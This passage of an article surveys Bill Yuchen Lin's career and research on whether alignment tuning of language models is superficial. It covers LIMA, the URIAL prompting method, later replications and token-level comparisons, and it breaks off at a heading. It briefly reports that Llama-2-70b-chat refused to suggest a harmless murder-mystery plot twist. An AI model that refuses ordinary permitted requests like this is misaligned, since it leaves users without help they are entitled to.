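# Bill Yuchen Lin on superficial alignment and the evaluation of aligned language models

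## Bill Yuchen Lin's career and the question he took up

Bill Yuchen Lin (林禹臣) is a computer scientist who works on large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok. Companies build these assistants in two stages. They first train a *base model* to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. They then train it further, a stage called *alignment tuning*, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The result is called an *aligned model*, a term that describes only its training, not its deeper goals.

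Lin's best-known work concerns how much the second stage changes a model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a paper from December 2023, he and his co-authors compared base and aligned models almost word by word and argued that tuning mostly alters style. If so, tuning should be cheap, and whatever the base model learned from its text probably remains in the model, including the things developers hoped to train out. If tuning changes more than style, a thousand good examples and a clever prompt won't replace it. Lin later led WildBench, a benchmark that scores aligned models on real users' requests, and co-wrote RewardBench, which tests the models that stand in for human judges during tuning.

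### From Shanghai to xAI

Lin studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2014 to 2018 and wrote his thesis on building a graph of common-sense facts. According to his CV, he did his PhD under Xiang Ren at the University of Southern California from August 2018 to December 2022. During the PhD he interned at Google and at Facebook's AI research lab. In February 2023 he joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where his manager was Yejin Choi, who had already co-authored some of his early work. His best-known papers date from the next two years. He is also an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington. Its *Bill Yuchen Lin* profile, which still lists him at AI2, includes evaluation, reward modeling and synthetic data among his subjects.

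By December 2025 he had moved to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. He describes himself on GitHub as a researcher there. SpaceX has since bought the company, and Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 of the researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since the purchase. Lin stayed, and 凤凰网's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese news article on the engineers who held shares when SpaceX went public, places him in June 2026 among the xAI staff who work on reasoning, post-training and code.

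His own profile at about that time listed his subject as reinforcement learning for coding. In reinforcement learning, software scores what a model produces and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Coding suits the method because a computer can check whether a program works, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, reports that the method has worked best on such checkable tasks. It is a large operation at xAI. He, an engineer who helps build the company's in-house framework for it, credits that framework with training Grok 4.1, Grok 4.2 and later models. So Lin now works on tuning meant to make models better programmers, which few people would call a matter of style.

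### Common sense, and transfer to new tasks

Lin's early research started from language models' lack of common sense. In the slides for his qualifying exam, *Improving Language Models with Common-Sense Knowledge for Reasoning* (2021), he drew a timeline of fields where machines had matched or passed people, such as translation, object recognition and speech. He put common sense at the end, with the date "202x?". By common sense he meant the everyday knowledge that most people share and the ability to reason with it.

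His main attempt to measure this was a benchmark called CommonGen, on which he was first author. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a model a few everyday concepts, which the model must use together in one plausible sentence. Given *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, a person might write that a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it. Many common-sense tests of the time were multiple choice, so a model only had to pick the sensible option rather than write one itself.

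The team took its concept sets from the captions of photographs and video clips, so that the words in each set could plausibly belong to one scene, and paid crowd workers to write reference sentences for the test. The dataset has 35,141 concept sets. No two concepts that appear together in a test example appear together in the training data, so a model can't rely on remembered combinations. One test example contains *pear*, *basket*, *pick*, *put* and *tree*. The training data never mentions pears, but knowing about apples is enough to write a sensible sentence with these words.

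Even the best model at the time, which the team built on Google's T5, scored only 28.86% on SPICE, a measure of how well the objects and relations in a sentence match those in human references. People scored only 52.43%, presumably because two people who see the same four words will picture different scenes. The models' mistakes are more informative than the gap in scores. They wrote well-formed sentences that used the right words but described things that don't happen, such as a dog throwing a frisbee or someone "giving massage to a table".

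These models had already trained on the task, with more than 67,000 example sentences. Given what Lin argued later, this may mean that the examples were enough to teach the form of the exercise, but that the plausibility had to come from somewhere else. The evidence is only suggestive, since the models were tiny by later standards. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) used the same test on newer models, with no training on the task.

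Two later papers dealt with transfer, meaning whether training on some tasks helps a model with new ones. CrossFit (2021), led by Qinyuan Ye and co-written by Lin and Ren, set up a standard experiment to test this. Researchers train a model on one group of language tasks, then give it a few labelled examples of a task from outside the group and measure how much the earlier training helps. The earlier training did help, and how much depended a lot on which tasks were used.

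ReCross, which Lin led and published in 2022, removed the need for labels. The method takes a handful of unlabelled inputs from the new task, searches the model's earlier training data for the most similar examples, and trains the model a little more on those. This beat the same model without the search. The premise is that the model already has the skill and that a few well-chosen examples can bring it out. ReCross still changed the model's weights, but it is a fairly short step from there to leaving the weights alone and putting the well-chosen examples into the prompt, which is how Lin later got base models to behave like assistants.

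In the same years he worked on finding the names of people and places in text (TriggerNER, AlpacaTag), on training language models across machines that keep their data private (FedNLP), and on correcting a model's errors continually as unfamiliar data arrives. The dblp bibliography *Bill Y. Lin* lists him as first author of SwiftSage (2023), an agent that combines fast and slow thinking in interactive tasks, and as last author of Lumos (2024), a training method for open-source agents. LLM-Blender (2023), led by Dongfu Jiang, is closer to the later benchmarks because it compares candidate answers from several models in pairs and merges the best of them.

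### How a base model becomes an assistant

Suppose someone types: how do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train a base model by adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. This is all the training does, over trillions of tokens. Given the wine question, a base model continues the kind of document in which that question might appear. The continuation could well be an answer, but it could also be a second question, about grass stains, or the rest of a forum post complaining about dinner guests. The model may have learned plenty about salt and cold water, but nothing in its training favoured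 answering the question over continuing the text in some other way.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) gives the model that preference. Developers collect example instructions with good answers and train the model on the pairs. The objective is still to raise the probability of the next token, but now only the answer's tokens count. After enough pairs, the model responds to the wine question with a reply about blotting and rinsing.

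*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually comes next. The model writes two or more replies to the wine question, and people mark which they prefer. One reply might start with the salt and another with the history of Burgundy. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer as a stand-in for human judgment. In the usual form, if answers *a* and *b* score r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a person prefers *a* is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This chance is one half when the scores are equal and nearly one when *a* scores much higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

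A user can also steer a model without training it or changing its weights, through *in-context learning*. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, such as three household questions with a good answer under each, and then adds the wine question. The natural way for a base model to continue the pattern is to answer that question.

This raises the question of whether the SFT pairs teach the model something about stains or only teach it to answer questions in a certain tone and at a certain length, using chemistry it had already learned.

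### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Meta, took the second view in *LIMA* and called it the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment adds a sense of which formats to use with users. Pretraining is the first stage of training and produces the base model. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains LIMA by analogy with students who already know the answer but become aware of it only after seeing a few good examples.

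Zhou and colleagues inferred from the hypothesis that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They tested this inference by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with answers, without RLHF. They drew 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a fiction-writing forum on Reddit, filtering strictly for quality, and wrote 200 themselves in the even tone of a helpful assistant. The remaining 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. They made the prompts as varied as possible while keeping the answers in one style.

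They named the resulting model LIMA, gave it and five other tuned models 300 new prompts, and asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with the others. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model that the team had tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. When the team graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, they rated half of them excellent and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

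Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-weight LLaMA supported the same conclusion. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped. Adding more examples of the same kind helped very little. LIMA also learned to refuse some harmful requests from few examples. Only 13 of its 1,000 training prompts touched on anything harmful, but it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

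This result was striking in 2023, when developers were collecting millions of instruction examples, and Zhou and colleagues thought it "strongly supports" the hypothesis. It certainly supports the corollary, but the corollary could hold even if the hypothesis is false, because a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. A thousand examples come to about 750,000 tokens, and the team trained on them several times over. A large model might quickly learn something substantial from that.

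The measurements couldn't settle this either. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) lists LIMA among several works that report win rates against other models. A win rate records which answer people preferred, so it doesn't separate how well an answer reads from how much it gets right. Most of the rival systems were also built on different base models, so a win over DaVinci003 may partly reflect LLaMA's pre-training. The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because both models started from the same LLaMA, but their fine-tuning data differed in quality as well as quantity. None of the five comparisons tested LIMA against plain LLaMA, whose knowledge it had supposedly kept and only learned to present.

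A more direct test is to run an aligned model and the base model it came from over the same text and see where their choices of the next token differ. Lin and his colleagues at AI2 did this before the end of the year.

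## The URIAL paper: comparing base and aligned models, then aligning by prompt alone

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7b, a base model from Meta with 7 billion weights, with Llama-2-7b-chat, the assistant that Meta made from it with SFT and RLHF. They first had the chat model answer a question in full, using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step rather than drawing one at random.

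At each token position in the answer, they then gave the base model the same question and the chat model's answer up to that point, and sorted all possible next tokens from most to least probable under the base model. The *base rank* is the place of the chat model's actual token in that list. If the question is q and the chat model's answer is o₁, o₂, o₃, …, the base rank at position t is the rank of oₜ under P_base(· | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁). A position is *unshifted* if the base rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is greater than 3.

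Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted, so 92.2% of the chat model's tokens were among the base model's top three. In an answer of 200 tokens, that makes about 155 tokens that the base model would also have put first, 29 that it would have put second or third, and 16 that it would have ranked lower. Two other pairs shifted less: 4.8% for Vicuna-7b, which other developers made from Llama-2-7b with SFT alone, and 5.2% for Mistral-7b and its SFT version. (The paper gives the range as 5 to 7% in one place and 5 to 8% in another. The wider range fits the figures better.)

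The tokens that shifted often were mostly stock words in a chatbot's answer, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot" and the first pieces of "apologize" and "Remember". Words that stated facts mostly didn't shift. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and most of the words about its size were at unshifted positions. For all three pairs, the list of frequently shifted tokens starts with the marker that ends a text. Without it, a base model that answers well may go on to make up another question.

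An answer about who created Superman illustrates a small shift. After "two American comic book", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%, while the base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. The position counts as marginal because "artists" ranked third in the base model, but the shift has little effect on the answer, since the chat model went on to write "artists and writers".

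The shift also shrank as the answer went on. The average base rank fell below 5 soon after the fifth token, and by the end the base model gave the chat model's tokens a probability close to 1. KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ (zero if identical), also fell. Lin and his co-authors took all this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which LIMA had supported only indirectly.

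### Limits of the token count

These percentages don't show what the base model would write alone, because at every position it continues text that the chat model has begun. If both models answered the same question greedily, and each token independently had a 77.7% chance of matching, the chance that the first ten tokens all matched would be 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%. The real figure is probably lower, because the shifts cluster at the start.

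Lin and colleagues say that base models behave much like aligned ones "when given an appropriate context as a prefix". They also report that the base model answers fluently once the text begins "Thank you for asking! The". This is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the base model. But those few opening words made the difference between a usable answer and an unusable one, so a small number of shifted tokens need not mean a small difference in behaviour.

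Part of the agreement would arise between almost any two competent models. For example, the name "Siegel" in the Superman answer is two tokens, "Sie" and "gel", and almost any model would predict the second after seeing the first. Text also tends to get easier to predict as more of it accumulates, which may explain some of the fading. Running an unrelated base model over the same answers would show how much of the 77.7% comes from this.

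The evidence that the shifted tokens are stylistic also has a weakness, because it consists largely of lists of the most frequent ones. A corrected date turns up only once, so words that recur across answers, such as greetings and "However", would come near the top of such a list even if tuning had also changed a fair number of facts.

Llama-2-7b-chat received Meta's *system prompt*, a set of general instructions placed before the conversation, which included being respectful and avoiding harmful content. The base model received only a plain question-and-answer layout. Some of the apologies and refusals may therefore come from the system prompt rather than the tuning. If so, the shift caused by tuning is smaller than reported, which favours the hypothesis.

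I think the most serious problem is that the count gives every token the same weight. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) points out that changing a single token can drastically alter the text that follows. For example, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses a harmful request or complies. How much the effect of tuning fades over the course of an answer also depends on the training method, at least for safety. With the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), tuning still strongly suppressed unsafe text 20 to 100 tokens into an answer.

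In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team directly measured how much individual tokens matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, one tuned version's predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of token positions, and the other's at more than 98%. The team then let the base model write solutions but swapped in the tuned model's choice at a small fraction of positions. Accuracy rose towards the tuned model's as the number of swaps grew. Swapping a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the tuned model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

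So a change that looks small when measured by Lin's method, counting the token positions that differ, can account for the whole gain in mathematical accuracy, which is hardly a matter of style. The same experiments also partly support Lin's view. Reinforcement learning mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model, so the base model could already produce the better solutions. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did.

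### Aligning a base model with a prompt

If a base model only needs the right opening, a prompt might supply it. Lin and his co-authors tried this in the second half of their paper with a method they called URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". The method puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question. This text contains a system prompt and three example questions with answers.

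The system prompt, which they adapted from Meta's, introduces a series of conversations between a human and a helpful, honest AI assistant. It calls for well-structured, detailed and engaging answers and rules out harmful ones. The three questions are about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole the user's money.

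They wrote URIAL's answers in a distinctive style, filling them with the kinds of token that had shifted in their comparison. A plain answer to the energy question names five sources on one line. URIAL's version opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list with a short explanation of each source, sums up, and offers to answer more questions. The reply about the thieving friend expresses sympathy, declines, suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft, and ends with a reminder that violence solves nothing.

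They tested URIAL against three other ways of prompting a base model:

- a bare template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins;
- three fixed examples with plain answers;
- three retrieved examples, which a search picks from about 800,000 instruction-answer pairs because they resemble the user's question.

Retrieval is close to what Lin had done in ReCross, except that the examples now go into the prompt. It is also slower than URIAL, because the prompt changes with every question. URIAL uses the same fixed text each time, so the computer can process it once and store the result.

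### How URIAL scored

To compare the methods, the team assembled just-eval-instruct, a test set of 1,000 instructions from existing collections. Of these, 800 test ordinary helpfulness and 200 are meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 graded answers to the first 800 from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, with a short reason for each grade, and ChatGPT graded answers to the other 200 for safety. People also compared pairs of answers, and their preferences matched the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

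On Llama-2-7b, the average score over the six aspects was 2.90 with the bare template, 3.18 with plain examples, 3.72 with retrieved examples and 4.33 with URIAL. So three well-styled examples on unrelated subjects beat three relevant ones. But much of URIAL's lead over retrieval came from safety, where it scored 4.29 against 2.17. Without safety, the averages are 4.34 for URIAL and 4.03 for retrieval.

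The comparison with tuned models attracted more attention:

| Base model | Average with URIAL | Average of tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) reported the same scores in the final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. URIAL beat the tuned versions of the two stronger base models but lost to that of the weakest. They concluded that when the base model is good, SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had thought, at least for the kinds of task they tested.

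A prompt of about a thousand tokens brought base models remarkably close to models that had taken a great deal of data and labour to tune. It is less clear whether the prompted models were better. Scores were compressed near the top of the scale, with GPT-3.5 averaging 4.75 and the better of two GPT-4 versions 4.80, although GPT-4 was plainly the stronger model. The prompted models' lead of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence. Clarity and engagement also depend partly on presentation, which the URIAL prompt prescribes, and Llama-2-70b with URIAL even outscored GPT-4 on engagement, by 4.85 to 4.61. LLM judges also have their own biases.

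Human annotators compared answers to 100 of the instructions and called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70b pairs a tie. When they preferred one answer, they chose URIAL's about twice as often as the tuned model's.

Some of URIAL's advantage over tuned models may come from bad tuning. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that this might promote harm. The tuned Mistral model wrongly stated that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name, Meta. Lin and his co-authors suggest that the tuned model lost this knowledge during SFT. If so, tuning changed the model's knowledge as well as its style, which is in tension with their main thesis.

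Lin and his colleagues wrote that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. In their results, the open models, including those with URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics.

### The reply from Lausanne

A group at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, took up the question directly. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, an established benchmark of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of just-eval-instruct came from this benchmark. Six of their nine comparisons, all on models from 2023 and 2024, came out as follows:

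| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70b | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-2-7b | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70b | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first answer only for Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, the same two models it had won on in the original paper. It lost every comparison on the average of both answers. These results suggest that tuning does not matter less as base models improve. Between Llama-2-70b and Llama-3-70b, URIAL's first-answer score barely changed, while the tuned version's rose by about 1.6 points. URIAL may have matched tuned models in 2023 because the tuning of the time was poor. Zhao and colleagues raise another possibility,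 that the best examples differ between base models and nobody had chosen URIAL's to suit the newer ones.

URIAL fell well short of tuning on coding and mathematics, where Lin and his co-authors had expected trouble. Llama-3-70b scored 4.35 on coding questions with URIAL and 7.85 after tuning, and 3.80 and 7.35 on mathematics. But the gap was just as wide for extracting information from a text, where the scores were 6.20 and 9.75. URIAL also did badly on follow-up questions, presumably because all three of its examples stop after one answer. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8b's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's score.

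URIAL's success is partly due to the *decoding settings*, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Lin and his co-authors had used greedy decoding with a penalty for repetition. With the same kind of settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7b (v0.2) scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More random settings made the base model's answers much worse when it had no examples, but made little difference to the tuned model. One effect of tuning, then, is to make bad continuations less likely, so that a random draw still gives a decent answer.

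The examples still help on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's. The same base model won about 3% of comparisons without examples and 8% with URIAL. The examples also seem to work largely through their form. Llama-3.1-8b scored 6.95 with the full URIAL prompt and 6.83 when the researchers removed the questions from the examples. When they instead paired the questions with answers from unrelated categories, the model scored 3.73, compared with 6.25 with no examples.

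Adding random examples from SkillMix, a high-quality set of 4,000 instructions and answers, raised first-answer scores until they levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Careful selection was more efficient. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8b's score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to its tuned version. However, they picked the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, and the gain on AlpacaEval was smaller, from 7.3% to 8.2%.

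They also gave prompting and SFT the same data, which is a fairer test than comparing three examples with a company's whole tuning process. On Mistral-7b (v0.2), the two did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples, and SFT kept improving with more. On Llama-3.1-8b, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. SFT was clearly better at follow-up questions on both models, even though its training examples, like those in the prompts, had only one turn.

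URIAL and SFT affected the model's predictions differently, even though their first-answer scores were similar. Zhao and colleagues measured KL divergence from base Mistral-7b along 25 fixed answers. With URIAL in the prompt, the model's predictions differed from the base model's for the first few tokens and then became almost identical. After SFT, they differed throughout the answer, even with only three training examples, and the difference was larger with 4,000.

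## Later evidence on how much alignment tuning changes a model

Most of the scores for LIMA and URIAL came from people or models judging how good an answer looked. School mathematics allows a stricter test, because the final number is either right or wrong.

### The objection from reasoning

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Mohit Raghavendra and two colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000 and, where they had enough data, up to 10,000 examples. They tested the models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores kept rising with more examples, though they should have levelled off early if tuning taught only a format. The rise roughly followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples,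 while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

In another experiment, they trained two copies of Llama-3-8b on a thousand examples each, one on LIMA's general examples and the other on worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these same problems, it preferred the less accurate LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

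It's less clear that the tuning taught the second copy any mathematics, since a thousand solutions is a small number to learn from. They may mainly have shown the model that it should work through a problem in steps. If so, the model already had most of the skill, and LIMA's examples didn't bring it out.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open models Tülu and Olmo, rejected LIMA's version of the superficial alignment hypothesis in a March 2025 Interconnects article, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He wrote that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it does better on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks it is wrong to call this superficial.

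But Lambert also thinks that tuning mostly draws out what a base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving everything around them. His team raised the average score of OLMoE, an open model, from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pre-training. He points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can raise mathematics scores more than supervised training on millions of solutions. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach the subject from scratch. Lambert therefore accepts that ability comes mainly from pre-training, but he denies that tuning adds only style.

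### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from ability. They retrained only the last layer of base Llama-2 models to imitate the predictions of the matching chat models. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. They called whatever chat-model behavior this reproduced superficial, because retraining the last layer changes which words the model chooses but not how it relates one part of the text to another.

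The retrained layer recovered all of the chat models' improvement on tests of toxic and harmful output. Averaged over the two model sizes, it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness but only 58% in mathematics:

| Version of Llama-2 | GSM8K, 7b | GSM8K, 13b | Truthfulness, 7b | Truthfulness, 13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
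| Base with retrained last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

In one of their examples, which asked for the total cost of some pastries, the model with the retrained layer set out its steps neatly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. At the first digit of the total, the base model favoured 8 and the chat model favoured 6. That difference would barely affect Lin's token count.

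### Token comparisons with reasoning models

Lin's method also gives a different result for models that reason at length before answering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, had such a model, with 32 billion weights, solve mathematics and science problems. At each position they checked whether a much smaller model would have chosen the same token. Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base model faded as the answer went on, as Lin had found. Disagreement between the reasoning model and a small model without reasoning training fell to about 20% of positions, then rose to about 30% and stayed there.

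The difference in size could explain some of this, since the small models had only 1.5 billion weights. But a small model with similar reasoning training agreed closely with the large one from the start, so the training probably matters more than size.

Many of the differing tokens were words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the beginnings of sentences. A model that writes "wait" often goes on to check its work, so these seemingly stylistic words are part of how it reaches the answer. Li and colleagues made use of this by letting the large model begin sentences and a smaller one finish them. The pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four benchmarks, with 30% to 50% less computation.

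Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) also reported new evidence for the hypothesis in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They gave base models a few examples and rough hints about what an answer should contain. The resulting answers were as similar to those of aligned models as the aligned models' answers were to each other. The hints presumably account for some of this similarity.

### The shortest program that reaches a given score

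Part of the trouble was that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues proposed a definition that replaces these words with a length in bits in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

Suppose a developer has a base model and wants it to solve 70% of the GSM8K problems. The developer can write a program that gives the model a prompt, trains it on some examples or adds new weights. Whatever prompt, examples or weights the program uses must be stored inside it and count towards its length. The *task complexity* is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

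C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights, and P_θ a program P that can use the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they could reach at each program length, without setting a cut-off for "short".

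No procedure can compute the true minimum in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best ones. Every length they report is therefore an upper bound. The lengths include the Python script but not the standard libraries it calls. The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and training examples, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits.

Some of the programs were tiny. On their own, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French rose from 22.63 to 34.43 with a program of 3,992 bits.

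URIAL and other prompts sit at the short end of the curve, where small programs bring fairly modest gains. The tested version used two examples from the task itself and an explanation of the task instead of Lin's original text. The URIAL script takes up 3,704 bits before the prompt is added, so a program of this size is mostly ordinary code. Programs that train the model on a few examples do best at medium lengths, and programs that carry new weights do best at the long end.

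The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) long. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so the program was probably just a complete set of retrained weights. The compressed training data came to only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that contained the data and repeated the training should be more than a thousand times shorter. The 6.2 gigabytes is therefore a very loose upper bound on the program length needed, and not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

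Alignment tuning sharply reduced the required program length. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After tuning, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits, a little over a kilobyte, brought almost no further gain. Tuning also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that the tuning of both models had included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test. The developers had therefore already supplied some of the information that the program would otherwise have needed to contain.

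The new definition lets them answer the objection that scores keep rising with more data. The target score is part of the definition, so a short program may be enough to reach 72% on a task where reaching 95% takes a very long one, and both facts are compatible with the hypothesis. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that superficial changes need not be limited to the last layer. When they tried changing only the last layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

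Using program length as the measure deals with much of the dispute over data, but it also partly changes the question. Program length measures how much information an adaptation needs, not how much the adaptation changes the model's behaviour. An instruction to work through each problem in steps fits easily into 545 bytes. The result for Olmo3-32B is therefore good evidence that the base model could already do most of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the program changed only the model's style.

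In *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on tuning, Lambert writes that the 2026 version of the hypothesis matches his intuition. He leaves open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale teaches a model new abilities or only draws out those it already has. One such run, for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, took about 28 days on 224 processors, and the scores were still rising when it ended.

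### Magpie: getting training data out of an aligned model

Lin's own later papers take a more practical approach to the question. He wrote several of them with Zhangchen Xu, Fengqing Jiang and others at the University of Washington, who usually led the work.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), on which Lin was last author, describes a cheap way to make instruction data. An aligned model takes its input in a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin and end. Xu and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, where a question would normally follow, and the model generated a plausible question. They then gave that question back to the model in the usual way and recorded its answer.

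They repeated this to get 4 million instructions with answers from two Llama-3 models. The method works even on models whose tuning loss was computed only on answer tokens. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models still retain the rough form of users' instructions.

For the main comparison, they fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 300,000 filtered examples generated by the 70-billion-weight Llama-3 assistant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for answer length, the judge chose the new model's answers over GPT-4-Turbo's 25.1% of the time. The figure was 22.9% for Meta's own tuned version of the same base model, which was trained on more than 10 million examples and also received preference tuning. Using SFT alone, the best result from an earlier public dataset was 14.6%. Meta's version scored slightly higher than the new model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

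On GSM8K, however, the Magpie model scored 47.9% and Meta's scored 71.7%. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the Magpie model's score to 63.1%. So again a model needed far less data to look like a good assistant than to become good at mathematics. The results also don't mean that Meta wasted its 10 million examples, because the model that wrote the Magpie data had been through extensive tuning, and the Magpie model gained some of the benefit by training on its answers.

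### Safety in the first few tokens

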